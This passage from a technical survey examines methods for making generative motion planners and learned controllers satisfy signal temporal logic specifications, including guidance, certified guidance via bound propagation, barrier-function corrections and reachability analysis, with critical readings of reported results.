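Guidance of this kind approximates sampling from a new distribution that multiplies the original probability of each trajectory by e^(αρ). The effect is easy to calculate in one dimension. Suppose a model's paths end on average 0.5 m short of a goal region, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and let ρ be the distance by which a path ends inside the region. For a normal distribution, the multiplication shifts the average by α times the variance, here 0.25α metres, and leaves the spread unchanged:

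| Strength α | Average end point | Share of paths that satisfy the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 m short | 16% |
| 1 | 0.25 m short | 31% |
| 4 | 0.5 m inside | 84% |
| 8 | 1.5 m inside | 99.9% |

Stronger guidance makes more paths satisfy the formula, but it also makes the paths less realistic, and no finite strength makes all of them satisfy it. At α = 8, the average path ends 2 m beyond the model's usual end point. That is four standard deviations, so the training data contain almost no such paths.

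### The trade-off between rules and realism

Zhong and colleagues measured this trade-off between following rules and realism on nuScenes, a dataset with 5.5 hours of driving from two cities. They simulated 100 scenes for 20 seconds each, replanning every half second. Each rule has its own measure of violation, such as the total speed above the limit. To measure realism, they took the average distance between histograms of acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) for simulated and recorded drivers. They also measured the share of cars that crashed or left the road. The table compares plain samples from the diffusion model with CTG's guided and filtered samples, and lower is better on every measure.

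| Rule | Violation | Deviation from real driving | Share of cars that crash or leave the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay below a speed limit | 1.380 → 0.019 | 0.396 → 0.359 | 0.301 → 0.165 |
| Drive at a set speed | 2.662 → 0.150 | 0.396 → 0.855 | 0.301 → 0.179 |
| Do not collide | 0.172 → 0.040 | 0.396 → 0.569 | 0.301 → 0.271 |
| Do not leave the road | 0.369 → 0.341 | 0.396 → 0.501 | 0.301 → 0.455 |
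| Reach a waypoint | 7.052 → 1.943 | 0.396 → 0.564 | 0.301 → 0.387 |

The speed limit did not make the driving less realistic. Zhong and colleagues had set it at a level that three quarters of the moving cars in the scene already obeyed. The target-speed rule required each car to drive at half its recorded speed, as in a traffic jam, and the deviation from real driving more than doubled. The rule against leaving the road barely worked, and the share of failing cars rose by half. That rule contains no requirement about other cars, so some of the extra failures may be collisions between cars that swerved to stay on the road.

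A test with the speed limit separated the effects of guidance and filtration. Filtration alone reduced the violation only from 1.380 to 1.327, while guidance alone reduced it to 0.039. Taking three gradient moves per denoising step instead of one lowered the violation from 0.019 to 0.016, but the deviation from real driving rose from 0.359 to 0.459.

CTG also handled a longer formula, which requires a car that enters a stop zone to stop there at some point and stay stopped for a given time. The violation measure, based on each car's lowest speed in the zone, fell from 2.573 to 0.528. It would be zero if every car stopped fully. These numbers don't give the share of trajectories that satisfy the formula, because a small average violation can mean either that most cars obey perfectly or that nearly all of them break the rule slightly.

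### More compliance in less time

The driving system by Meng and Fan combines training with guidance. Its formula is a template with seven parameters, including the manoeuvre (keep lane, change left or change right), the speed limits and the safe distance. For each recorded trajectory, they chose parameters that give ρ = 0, so the trajectory only just satisfies the formula. A recording shows only one of the things a driver could have done, so they used an optimiser to generate 64 alternative trajectories for each scene and manoeuvre. They trained a diffusion model on this enlarged dataset. A second network adjusts only the outputs that violate the formula, and guidance acts only in the last five of the 100 denoising steps.

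About 75% of the optimiser's examples satisfied their formulas, but only 5% of the outputs of a standard diffusion model trained on them did. CTG's guidance raised this to 27%, and the full system reached 54%. The full system took 0.8 seconds per scene, compared with 13.6 seconds for CTG. Training the second network with the robustness loss max(0, 0.5 − ρ) gave 57% compliance before guidance. A loss that rewards variety among the satisfying trajectories gave 44%, but its trajectories covered a larger area of the road.

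In closed-loop simulation, 76% of the candidate trajectories satisfied the rules, compared with 70% for CTG. Meng and Fan had set the parameters to the loosest values found in the training data, which may explain why both figures are higher than before. Both figures describe candidate plans, not the path the car finally drove. The evidence on crashes is weak because there were only 26 trials, so the reported collision rates of 7.7% and 11.5% correspond to two and three crashes.

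Replanning creates a problem for formulas with deadlines. If a planner makes a new plan every half second and evaluates F[0,5](g ≤ 1) from the current moment each time, the car gets another five seconds with every plan and may never arrive. The planner has to shorten the window as time passes and keep track of what the car has already done. Reinforcement learning also requires this kind of memory.

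### Guidance through a learned world model

CTG can compute ρ because it has a model of how a car moves. Many robot policies output only actions, such as motor commands, and nobody has an exact formula for how a can behaves in a robot's gripper. *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, 2026) trains a separate network, called a world model, to predict the next state from the current state and action. It feeds a proposed sequence of actions through the world model, computes ρ on the predicted states, and passes the gradient back through the world model to the actions. After denoising ends, it takes a few more gradient steps on the final actions.

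In their experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a can and drop it into a box while keeping the can within 5° of upright, written G(R_zz > cos 5°), where R_zz is the cosine of the tilt. They ran each method 50 times:

| Method | Average tilt | Runs that violated the formula | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided policy | 8.51° | 84% | 100% |
| Sample several plans and pick the best | 8.42° | 82% | 98% |
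| Guidance through the world model | 1.93° | 4% | 100% |

As with CTG, choosing among unguided samples helped very little, and most of the improvement came from the gradient. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one task and one formula, and two violations in 50 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14%. The formula is also easy to guide toward, because the tilt limit applies separately at every moment and can be checked on a short sequence of actions. A requirement such as "return the can to the shelf within a minute" would need predictions far beyond the next few actions. Zoellner and colleagues name long requirements as a limitation of most existing STL guidance. Longer predictions also let the world model's errors grow, so a trajectory that satisfies the formula in the model's predictions may violate it in reality.

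### Many robots at once

*Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model on the trajectories of a single robot and uses guidance to plan for teams. Each robot can have a different formula, such as one for visiting three places in order or patrolling them repeatedly. The guidance score combines ρ for all robots with a penalty for plans that the robots' collision-avoiding controller can't follow closely.

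Guided samples can still violate their formulas, and Eappen and colleagues cite success rates of 50–80% in related work. Their planner checks each robot's plan using the exact robustness and redraws the plans that fail, up to 40 times. With 32 simulated robots, at least 84% of runs met all formulas without a collision. A conventional optimiser that planned for each robot separately averaged 64%. On a larger map with 128 robots, success dropped to the level of the conventional optimiser, and the reported safety rate was 42%, compared with 95% for 32 robots.

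These rates are based on a relaxed interpretation of time. A robot may fall behind its plan while it avoids others, and Eappen and colleagues count the formula as satisfied if the states at some increasing sequence of moments satisfy it. The time windows therefore count steps of the plan, not seconds, so a delivery "within five steps" can succeed even if it arrives late by the clock. At 32 robots, the average delay per robot was 1.3 to 1.9 times the time a single robot needs for its whole task.

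### Giving the formula to the network

TeLoGraF instead trains a network to take the formula as an input and generate a trajectory for it without any guidance. Meng and Fan represent a formula as a graph with one node for each operator and predicate. A node records the operator's type and time window, or the position and size of the object that the predicate refers to. A graph neural network, in which each node repeatedly combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, compresses the graph into a list of 256 numbers. A flow-matching model, which is related to a diffusion model and learns a direction of travel from noise to data, then uses this list to produce the trajectory.

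Meng and Fan generated 200,000 formulas across five simulated environments, with example trajectories for each. The formulas follow four patterns: reach one goal, reach some combination of goals, reach goals in a fixed order, or reach some goals only after others. In testing, their system drew 1,024 trajectories per formula and kept the one with the highest robustness. In an environment with car-like motion, the selected trajectories satisfied 97% of the training formulas but only 45% of new formulas from the same four patterns. On a simulated robot arm, a version using a tenth of the usual steps ran 124 times faster than a conventional gradient-based planner and satisfied more formulas.

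They also tested how much the network depends on the way a formula is written. They repeated parts of the formulas without changing the meaning, for example by turning "A and B" into "A and B and B". The satisfaction rate fell for every type of network they tried, but less for those that use the graph.

*Vision-TL-Action* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) removes the object positions from the graph and gives the network camera images instead. On a robot-arm benchmark with 128 tasks, at least one of 1,024 trajectories satisfied the formula in 67% of tasks, compared with 59% for a version that received the exact positions. With a single trajectory per task, the rates were 3.4% with images and 4.7% with exact positions. If each trajectory had the same 3.4% chance of success on every task, 128 trajectories per task would solve about 99% of the tasks. The reported figure is 47%, so the chance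 of success must differ greatly between tasks.

The test program also used exact object positions from the simulator to determine whether any of the 1,024 trajectories succeeded. A real robot with only camera images would need another way to pick a successful trajectory, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The images also matter less than one might expect. The system still solved 23% of the tasks when blank images replaced both views, compared with 66% in the same test with the real images.

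### Splitting the formula before generating

A network doesn't need to process formulas if another program first breaks them into simpler instructions. The three-stage planner by Liu, Hou and colleagues, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses system recordings that weren't collected for any particular task. It is "zero-shot", meaning it handles new formulas without retraining.

The first stage rewrites the formula as conditions that require the system either to reach a region at some time in an interval or to stay in a region throughout an interval. It introduces a variable for any time the formula leaves open, so F[0,5] G[0,2](g ≤ 1) becomes "choose a time λ between 0 and 5, and stay within a metre of the goal from λ to λ + 2". Next, a search program chooses the times and a sequence of waypoints, using a network that estimates the system's travel time between points. A diffusion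 model then generates a short piece of trajectory between each pair of consecutive waypoints, subject to the "stay" conditions, and the program joins the pieces.

Liu and colleagues prove that a trajectory satisfies a formula without "or" if and only if the trajectory meets all the conditions for some choice of times. If the formula contains "or", the rewriting can reject good plans, because the program replaces "always in the left or the right lane" with "always in the left lane, or always in the right lane". Every plan that satisfies the new version also satisfies the original, but the planner can no longer change lanes.

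Their soundness proof applies to the planned states. Whether the real system can follow the plan depends on the learned model, and they test this only in simulation, where they report a high success rate on long tasks that a guided diffusion model failed. *DAG-STL* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same group, keeps the hierarchical design and still separates logical reasoning from motion generation.

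The table summarises the main systems. Its rates come from different tasks and count different things, so they don't rank the methods.

| System | Kind of formula | Trained or guided | Reported result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTG, Zhong and colleagues | Traffic rules and combinations of two rules | Guided | Violation measures only, e.g. 1.380 → 0.019 for a speed limit | None |
| Driving policy, Meng and Fan | One template with seven parameters | Both | 54% of candidate trajectories; 76% in closed loop with loose limits | None |
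| World-model guidance, Zoellner and colleagues | One "always" formula | Guided | 96% of 50 runs | None |
| Multi-robot planner, Eappen and colleagues | Five patterns per robot, plus team tasks | Guided, with repeated sampling | At least 84% of runs with 32 robots | Exact check of accepted plans, none for execution |
| TeLoGraF, Meng and Fan | Four patterns with many variations | Trained | 45% of new formulas for a simulated car, best of 1,024 | None |
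| Vision-TL-Action, Liu and colleagues | Similar patterns, with objects identified in images | Trained | 67% on a robot arm, best of 1,024; 3.4% with one sample | None |
| Zero-shot planner, Liu and colleagues | General formulas, with a restriction on "until" | Trained without formulas, then search | High success in simulation | Proof for the plan, none for execution |

### Why guidance fails

A gradient only indicates which small change raises ρ, and sometimes every small change lowers it. Suppose a car may park in either of two bays, one 5 m away behind a barrier and the other 8 m away on an open road. The robustness of "or" takes the larger value, so the gradient steers the car towards the nearer bay. A smoothed maximum hardly helps, because at a sharpness of β = 2 the nearer bay gets 99.8% of the weight. The path reaches a local optimum at the barrier, where any small change brings it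 closer to a collision or further from the nearer bay, and the score improves only after a long detour. *Zero-Shot Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Disjunctive Branch Selection* (Ye, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a heuristic to handle the alternatives in an "or", together with a network that takes the current map as input.

The parts of a formula can also conflict. If the goal lies near an obstacle, moving the path towards the goal also moves it closer to the obstacle. Because ρ takes a minimum, its gradient comes only from whichever requirement is worse, so successive corrections can push the path back and forth. Each denoising step of the diffusion model also moves the path back towards the training data. Liu and colleagues say that earlier guided systems handle only simpler STL tasks mainly because robustness is difficult to optimise and optimising it conflicts with keeping the motion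 feasible.

Guidance is also hard to time because early in the process the trajectory is mostly noise, and its robustness carries little information about the final path. Guidance that starts late, as in Meng and Fan's driving system, is faster and works on a recognisable path. But by then the path may already pass an obstacle on the wrong side, and a few small corrections are unlikely to move it to the other.

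Some formulas have no solution. If the obstacle in the parking example is 0.8 m from the goal point, every position within 1 m of the goal is at most 1.8 m from the obstacle, so no path can both reach that region and stay 2 m from the obstacle. The highest possible robustness is −0.1, for a path that stops 1.1 m from the goal and 1.9 m from the obstacle. A guided generator that optimises perfectly returns this path, which misses both requirements by 0.1 m, and gives no sign that the request was impossible. More often in practice, a formula is physically possible to satisfy but outside what the training data cover. The multi-robot planner accepts new target regions only within the area its training data covered, and Meng and Fan observe more generally that the original data heavily constrain the output of guided models.

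An exact check of each finished trajectory takes little computation and catches these failures, so a planner can try again or refuse. But the check covers only that one plan, and a high satisfaction rate over many plans does not guarantee that the next will satisfy its formula. Merely switching to new formulas of the same four patterns lowered TeLoGraF's rate from 97% to 45%. A guarantee for a generator would have to cover every noise input it can receive, which is the aim of Giacomarra and colleagues' certified guidance.

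## Can every output of a generative model be proved to satisfy a formula?

A proof covering every output is usually impossible for an unmodified model, because some of its outputs violate the formula. Giacomarra and colleagues drew paths from models trained on four planning tasks, and at most 47% of the paths in each task satisfied the formula. Their method, certified guidance, leaves the trained network unchanged but restricts its input noise to regions where every output is proved to satisfy the formula.

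The method builds on the satisfaction probability, the share of latent probability that falls on noise inputs whose outputs satisfy φ:

P(φ) = ∫_S p(z) dz

Here p is the density of the noise, and S is the set of noise inputs that produce paths that satisfy φ. In the toy parking generator, which has one noise input z, S contains every z ≥ −1 and P(φ) is about 0.84. Finding all of S is infeasible for a real network, so certified guidance looks for a part of S that is simple enough to describe and prove correct.

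### Finding and proving a box

The method looks for boxes, regions in which each noise number can vary within a fixed interval. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random noise input and follow the gradient of ρ uphill, to a noise input z* whose path satisfies φ with a good margin.
2. Put a small box around z* in which each noise number can differ from its value in z* by up to 0.01.
3. Compute a lower bound on the formula's truth value over the whole box, counting "true" as 1 and "false" as 0. If the bound is 1, every noise input in the box produces a satisfying path.
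4. Enlarge the box by 0.005 on every side and repeat the proof. Stop when the proof fails or the box would overlap an earlier one, and keep the last box that passed.
5. Start again from a new random noise input.
6. From then on, draw noise only from the boxes that passed.

The gradient search in step 1 is ordinary guidance, used here only to choose where to look. A poor choice wastes time but can't make the result wrong, because every box has to pass the proof in step 3.

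In the toy generator, a search that starts at z = −2 increases ρ until z reaches about −0.4, where the goal requirement becomes the weaker part of φ and z no longer affects ρ. The box around −0.4 grows until its lower edge reaches −1, so it covers −1 to 0.2 and contains 42% of the latent probability. A second search might start at z = 1, where the gradient is zero. Its box grows until it meets the first, so it covers 0.2 to 1.8. Together the boxes contain about 81% of the latent probability, out of the 84% that satisfies φ.

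### Bounding a network over a whole box

A box contains infinitely many noise inputs, too many to test one by one, so step 3 uses bound propagation, which calculates limits on the output from limits on the input.

The simplest version is interval bound propagation, which computes a lowest and highest possible value for every number in the network, layer by layer. These bounds are always valid but often very loose. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is 0, but interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1] because it doesn't account for both terms being the same number. Generated paths contain many such dependencies because all positions are computed from the same noise. Suppose two cars are 10 + z and 4 + z metres along a road, with z in [−1, 1]. The gap is always 6 m. The intervals place the first car in [9, 11] and the second in [3, 5], which only bounds the gap between 4 and 8 m, so the method can't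 prove that it is at least 5 m.

Linear bound propagation bounds each number above and below by linear functions of the noise. In the example, (10 + z) − (4 + z) simplifies to 6, so the proof succeeds. The method has to approximate the nonlinear parts of the network. A common nonlinear part is the function max(0, x), which has a kink at zero. For x in [−1, 1], this function lies above the line x and below the line (x + 1)/2. At x = 0, the upper line is 0.5 too high. For x in [−0.1, 0.1], the error is only 0.05, which is why the method starts with very small boxes.

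Each kink inside the box adds an error of this kind, and later layers can magnify it, so the bounds get looser as networks grow. Nath, Yin and Chou say in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) that verification tools handle networks of a few hundred neurons, while generative planners often have millions.

Giacomarra and colleagues used CROWN, a linear method, and added the true-or-false semantics of STL to the network's computation, so the bounds apply directly to the formula. They also tried interval bounds but found them too loose to be useful. With either method, a failed proof doesn't mean the box contains a violation.

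### Why the result holds with probability 1

The certified generator first picks a box with probability proportional to the box's probability under the latent distribution. Then it draws each noise number from a normal distribution truncated to the box's interval for that number. Every possible draw lies in a box whose paths have all been proved to satisfy φ, so the generated path satisfies φ with probability 1.

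Inside the boxes, the new density is the old one divided by a constant, the boxes' total probability p(B):

p_φ(z) = p(z) / p(B) for z in a box, and 0 elsewhere

The constant cancels in the ratio of two noise inputs' likelihoods. In the toy generator, z = 0 is 1.65 times as likely as z = 1, both before and after the restriction. Giacomarra and colleagues require these ratios to be preserved so that the certified generator stays close to what the original learned from data.

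Sampling only from the latent boxes proved to satisfy the formula can change how often a generator produces each kind of output. Suppose a generator passes an obstacle on the left for 70% of noise inputs and on the right for 30%, and all these paths satisfy the formula. If the proved boxes that lead left contain 1% of the total latent probability and those that lead right contain 2%, the certified generator will go right twice as often as left, even though relative likelihoods inside the boxes are unchanged.

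### Results on four tasks

Giacomarra and colleagues tested a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model. They measured the satisfaction rate by drawing paths until 200 satisfied the formula and dividing 200 by the number of draws. The arrows lead from the unguided to the guided rate:

| Task | Requirement | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | Keep clear of the walls | 0.08 → 1.00 | 0.26 → 0.87 |
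| Crossroad | Stay on the road and turn left | 0.27 → 0.72 | 0.36 → 1.00 |
| Obstacles | Avoid the obstacles and reach the goal | 0.11 → 0.96 | 0.09 → 0.56 |
| City | Fly a drone without hitting buildings | 0.47 → 0.99 | No result |

The certified rate was 1.00 in all seven cases. Correct proofs guarantee this result, so it is more a check on the software than a separate finding. The low unguided rates are more surprising, because every training path in the maze and obstacle tasks avoided collisions, but the models produced paths that crashed. The models had learned the general shape of the paths without any explicit information about which regions were forbidden.

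The diffusion results also come from easier conditions. Giacomarra and colleagues trained the diffusion model on shorter paths to keep the proofs manageable and loosened the formulas so that the gradient search could reach satisfying paths. The search tended to end up in the same few regions, which made it harder to find new boxes.

The paper also compares how likely the chosen noise inputs were under the original distribution. For the GAN, certified samples were more likely than guided ones in all four tasks. For the diffusion model, they were less likely in all three of its tasks, although the paper makes the general claim that certified trajectories are at least as likely as guided ones. In the maze, a certified sample from the diffusion model typically had about 1/90 the density of a guided one.

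A generator could also score very well on likelihood while producing nearly identical paths, if it were confined to one small box of noise inputs near zero, where the most likely inputs lie. In the crossroad and obstacle tasks, the certified GAN samples were more likely than satisfying samples from the unrestricted GAN, which would be expected if the boxes lie unusually close to zero.

### The cost of a proof

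One proof took about 2 minutes for the GAN and about 120 minutes for the diffusion model. A diffusion model runs its network once per denoising step, so the bounds have to pass through the network that many times. Giacomarra and colleagues reduced the number of steps to 6 to make the proofs feasible. A diffusion model's noise input must also have as many numbers as the path, whereas a GAN's can be smaller. They could not certify the diffusion model for the drone, where three coordinates at each of 30 time steps would give 90 noise numbers and the model needed more denoising steps to produce good paths.

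Each time a box grows, it needs another proof. Growing a box from a half-width of 0.01 to 0.1 takes 19 successful proofs, or 38 minutes for the GAN and 38 hours for the diffusion model. Giacomarra and colleagues allowed up to 20 boxes for the GAN and 5 for the diffusion model, but a computer can work on several boxes in parallel.

Once the boxes existed, the certified GAN produced 200 satisfying paths in about half a second, while guidance took about 20 minutes because it ran a separate search for each path. But the unguided GAN took only 3 seconds to produce 200 satisfying paths, even though most of its draws failed. A program that draws from the unguided GAN, checks each path exactly and discards the failures also never returns a path that violates φ. It needs no proofs, works with any new formula, and keeps the original distribution over all satisfying paths, including those outside the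 boxes. The certified GAN is about 0.0125 seconds faster per path than this program, so a single 2-minute proof saves time overall only after 9,600 paths.

The certified generator's advantage is that its first draw always satisfies the formula. If the original model satisfies the formula in 8% of draws, 50 draws have a 1.5% chance of all failing, which could matter to a robot that needs a plan by a fixed deadline. The advantage is larger for formulas that the original model satisfies only once in a million draws, provided the gradient search can still find a starting point.

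### How much of the original generator remains

Even a generator that always returns the same satisfying path satisfies φ with probability 1. The usefulness of certified guidance therefore depends on how much of the latent probability the boxes contain. Giacomarra and colleagues' algorithm calculates this total, but they don't report it, though they describe the boxes as a small subset of the latent space.

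Simple arithmetic shows how small. The probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides, so it shrinks quickly as the number of noise inputs grows. The GANs have about one noise number per time step, which means about 15 in the obstacle task and 24 in the maze. The table gives the largest possible probability of a single box, which it has when its centre is at zero:

| Half-width of the box | Successful proofs needed | Probability with 15 noise numbers | Probability with 24 noise numbers |
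|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 0.5 | 99 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 | 199 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 399 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The last row isn't achievable for these two tasks, because only 11% and 8% of the unguided GAN's paths satisfied the formula and the boxes can't contain a larger share of the latent probability than that. Even a box with a half-width of 1 would take more than six hours to prove and keep at most 0.3% of the latent probability in the obstacle task. Twenty such boxes would keep at most 6%, and less in practice because they can't all be centred at zero.

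The paths can still vary when the total is low, because many noise inputs may lead to almost the same path and a few well-placed boxes could cover the main routes. The published plots show some variety among the certified GAN's paths. Giacomarra and colleagues judge this variety to be good, but they report no measure of it, such as the share of the original model's routes that the boxes still cover.

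### Limits of the certificate

The proof applies to one value of the condition y, such as one exact starting position. If the car starts ten centimetres further left, the network computes a different function of the noise, and the guarantees for the old boxes no longer apply. Giacomarra and colleagues leave to future work guarantees that hold across all starting conditions. For now, a vehicle needs a new set of proofs each time it replans from its measured position.

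For the diffusion model, the proof also depends on the sampler. The usual sampler adds fresh noise at every denoising step. Giacomarra and colleagues use a deterministic version, denoising diffusion implicit models, in which all the randomness comes from the initial noise. The same trained network can run with either sampler, but the guarantee doesn't hold with the usual one because the boxes don't restrict the noise added during denoising.

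A certificate proves only that the outputs satisfy the formula, and the formula may omit part of the intended task. In the drone task, the description also includes a height limit, but the printed formula covers only the buildings, so a drone that flew far above the city would satisfy it.

The crossroad formula has a problem with time. For the GAN, it reads

φ = G[0,23](on the road) ∧ F[0,23] G[0,23](in the left exit)

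The nested windows can reach time 46, but the path ends at time 23. If the software made no assumption about the missing samples, it could fully evaluate only the inner window that begins at time 0, so the car would have to be in the left exit from the start. If it cuts windows off at the last sample, or repeats the last sample, the second part of the formula is true exactly when the car is in the left exit at time 23. This is a sensible test of a left turn, but it doesn't require the car to stay in the exit for 23 steps, as the formula appears to. The obstacle task uses the same nesting for reaching the goal. A reader of the certificate needs to know which convention the software used.

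Finally, the proof covers only the positions the network plans at the sampled times, and a real car may not be able to follow them.

### Correcting the plan during denoising

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the model start from any noise and corrects the path at every denoising step so that the path has to meet the requirement by the end. The method is based on control barrier functions, which engineers normally use to keep a moving system inside a safe region.

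Let b be the margin of one planned point, for example its distance to an obstacle minus 2 m. Let v be the movement of that point in one denoising step, and b′ the rate at which the margin changes with movement. The method requires

b′v + c(b − s) ≥ 0

where c sets how fast the margin must improve and s is a small extra margin. Suppose c = 0.1, s = 0.02 m, and a planned point is 1 m too close to the obstacle, so b = −1. The point then has to move away by at least 0.102 m in this step. If the network proposes 0.3 m, the program accepts it. If it proposes 0.05 m, the program increases the movement to 0.102 m, the smallest change that meets the condition. A point with b = 1 may still approach the obstacle, but by no more than 0.098 m. After 50 steps, the point that started 1 m too close is at least 1 cm beyond the limit. Without the extra margin s, the condition alone would only guarantee that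 it came within about 5 mm of the limit.

The smallest correction for all points together is the solution of a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The guarantee assumes that the denoising steps are small enough for this step-by-step argument to hold. In the preprint of the same title, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) report a margin on a maze task of −0.983 for the uncorrected diffusion model and −0.0000002 for the basic corrected version. They attribute the remaining violation to rounding or to effects between samples. The average task score fell from 1.02 to 0.77, and the time per denoising step rose from 0.007 to 0.106 seconds. In a robot-arm task, by contrast, the correction raised the reward from 0.650 to 0.925, possibly because the joint limits it enforced also prevented collisions.

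The correction can also create useless paths. A planned point may get stuck on the edge of an obstacle while the next point moves to the far side, so the path jumps through the obstacle even though every sampled point meets the requirement. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap and offer two variants that relax the condition early in the process and tighten it towards the end.

*SafeDiffuser* scales much better than certified guidance. Its maze model used 256 denoising steps, and it needs no bounds on the network. But it handles a much smaller part of STL, namely formulas of the form G(b ≥ 0), where b is differentiable, or several of these joined by "and". A formula such as "reach the goal within five seconds" doesn't fit this form without further choices, because it leaves open which point of the path has to be at the goal.

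*MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues) extends the idea to several agents that must stay safe jointly. *CoBL-Diffusion* (2024) uses barrier functions in their usual role, keeping a system safe as it moves through time, and notes that *SafeDiffuser* instead uses them to keep the plan safe over the denoising steps. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) refines the path at each denoising step by combining barrier functions with model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short sequence of actions using a model of the robot. It improved safety and task success over earlier methods in four simulated robot-arm scenarios and was also tested on a physical arm.

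Other recent work provides weaker guarantees. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies constraints to the output distribution of trained diffusion models, so individual outputs may still violate them. *Training-Free Guided Diffusion for Planning* bounds the error between ideal and practical guidance and derives a probability that the output meets its constraints.

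### Proving the execution instead of the generator

Nath and colleagues avoid the problem of large networks by verifying a small controller instead of the generator. They draw a plan from the generator, fix that plan, and prove that the controller can follow it safely. In most of their tests, the controller has two layers of eight neurons, small enough for linear bounds. The proof covers every starting state in a small region and every disturbance up to a stated size, and it accounts for the controller's reactions at each step. Plans that pass go into a library. At run time, the generator produces a new plan, and the robot follows the most similar plan in the library.

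The larger the library, the less this substitution changes the robot's behaviour. If 5% of the generator's plans are close to a particular safe route, 60 draws are enough to give the library a 95% chance of containing a plan close to that route. This holds under the paper's assumptions, which include a system without disturbances.

In a simulation of a quadcopter moving in a vertical plane, 78.5% of 126 plans from a diffusion model were safe when executed directly, compared with 94.4% with the small controller and 100% with certified plans. When a vision-language model produced the plans from an image and a text instruction, 16% of 50 runs were safe if the controller followed the plans unchecked, compared with 100% for certified plans. As with certified guidance, both 100% results follow from discarding everything the proof doesn't cover.

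The proofs took about two minutes per plan for this quadcopter and 36 minutes for a three-dimensional one with 12 state variables. Much of this work can be reused when the obstacles change, because a program can compare the stored regions with the new obstacles. This comparison took 0.12 seconds in one test. In certified guidance, however, a new obstacle changes the formula and requires new proofs.

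Nath and colleagues also argue for proof over sampling. In one scenario, a million random simulations produced only seven collisions, while the computed region of possible positions overlapped the obstacle immediately. The seven collisions prove that a violation is possible. Nath and colleagues describe the overlap as certifying this, but the region includes positions the quadcopter can't reach, so it might overlap the obstacle even if no collision could occur.

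The guarantee holds only if the model of the robot's motion and the limit on the disturbances are correct. It covers only requirements to stay in a safe region throughout and be in the goal region at the end. But it applies to the path the robot actually drives, which certified guidance and *SafeDiffuser* leave to a separate controller.

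## Can a learned controller be proved to satisfy a formula in a feedback loop?

Researchers have proved that learned controllers with up to a few hundred neurons satisfy STL formulas, mostly simple ones covering a few seconds of operation. A controller is harder to verify than a generator because it acts repeatedly, and any looseness in the limits that bound propagation gives for one action carries over into the next.

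### Following a set of states through the loop

The standard method is reachability analysis. Instead of simulating one trajectory, a program follows the reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so the program computes an enclosure, a simpler set that certainly contains it:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible current state.
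2. Bound the controller's outputs over this set.
3. Push the states and outputs through the system's equations, allowing for every permitted disturbance, and enclose the results in a new set.
4. Repeat until the sets cover the length of the formula.

If no enclosure touches an obstacle, no trajectory hits one. The method is sound, but it can fail to prove a true claim when an enclosure is too large.

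Most physical systems move continuously, but the controller updates its action only every tenth of a second or so. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a tool that encloses the motion between updates. For each short time step, it approximates the motion by a polynomial and picks a trial interval for the error. It then applies the equations of motion to the polynomial plus this interval. If the resulting error lies inside the trial interval, the polynomial plus the interval contains the true motion throughout the step, so the proof also covers the times between updates. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the interval and tries again.

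### Why the enclosures grow

Suppose the next state is x + u, and the controller chooses u = −x/2, so it halves the state at every step. The state starts between 1 and 2. The simplest enclosure uses interval arithmetic and treats x and u as independent:

| Step | True set | Interval enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−1.5, 1.875] |

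At the first step, u lies between −1 and −0.5. The lower limit of 0 comes from pairing x = 1 with u = −1, although the controller only chooses −1 when x = 2. The true set halves in width at every step, while the enclosure grows by 50%. After ten steps, the enclosure is about 58 wide and the true set is 0.001 wide. Every trajectory satisfies "always x ≥ 0", but interval arithmetic can't prove this beyond the first step.

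The remedy is to track how the control depends on the state. The starting state can be written as x = 1.5 + 0.5z, with z between −1 and 1. The control is then u = −0.75 − 0.25z, and the next state is their sum, 0.75 + 0.25z, which has the exact range [0.5, 1]. The state after that is 0.375 + 0.125z, with range [0.25, 0.5].

A neural network isn't linear, so a linear description of its output needs an error interval. Suppose a tool can only establish that u = −x/2 ± 0.05. Even if the tool keeps the link between u and x, the lower limits on x are 0.45, 0.175, 0.0375 and −0.03, and the proof of "always x ≥ 0" fails at the fourth step. A real tool may get further, because the error interval often shrinks along with the set of states. DiffReach passes the linear form and its error interval from the equations of motion to the network and back. According to Shen and Chou, earlier tools with a similar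 design typically reduced the states to plain intervals before bounding the network, which loses the link.

Splitting the starting set also helps. If a program divides [1, 2] into four equal pieces and follows each separately, plain interval arithmetic proves x ≥ 0 at the second step too. But each additional state variable multiplies the number of pieces. Splitting the range of each of a drone's 12 state variables into four would produce almost 17 million pieces.

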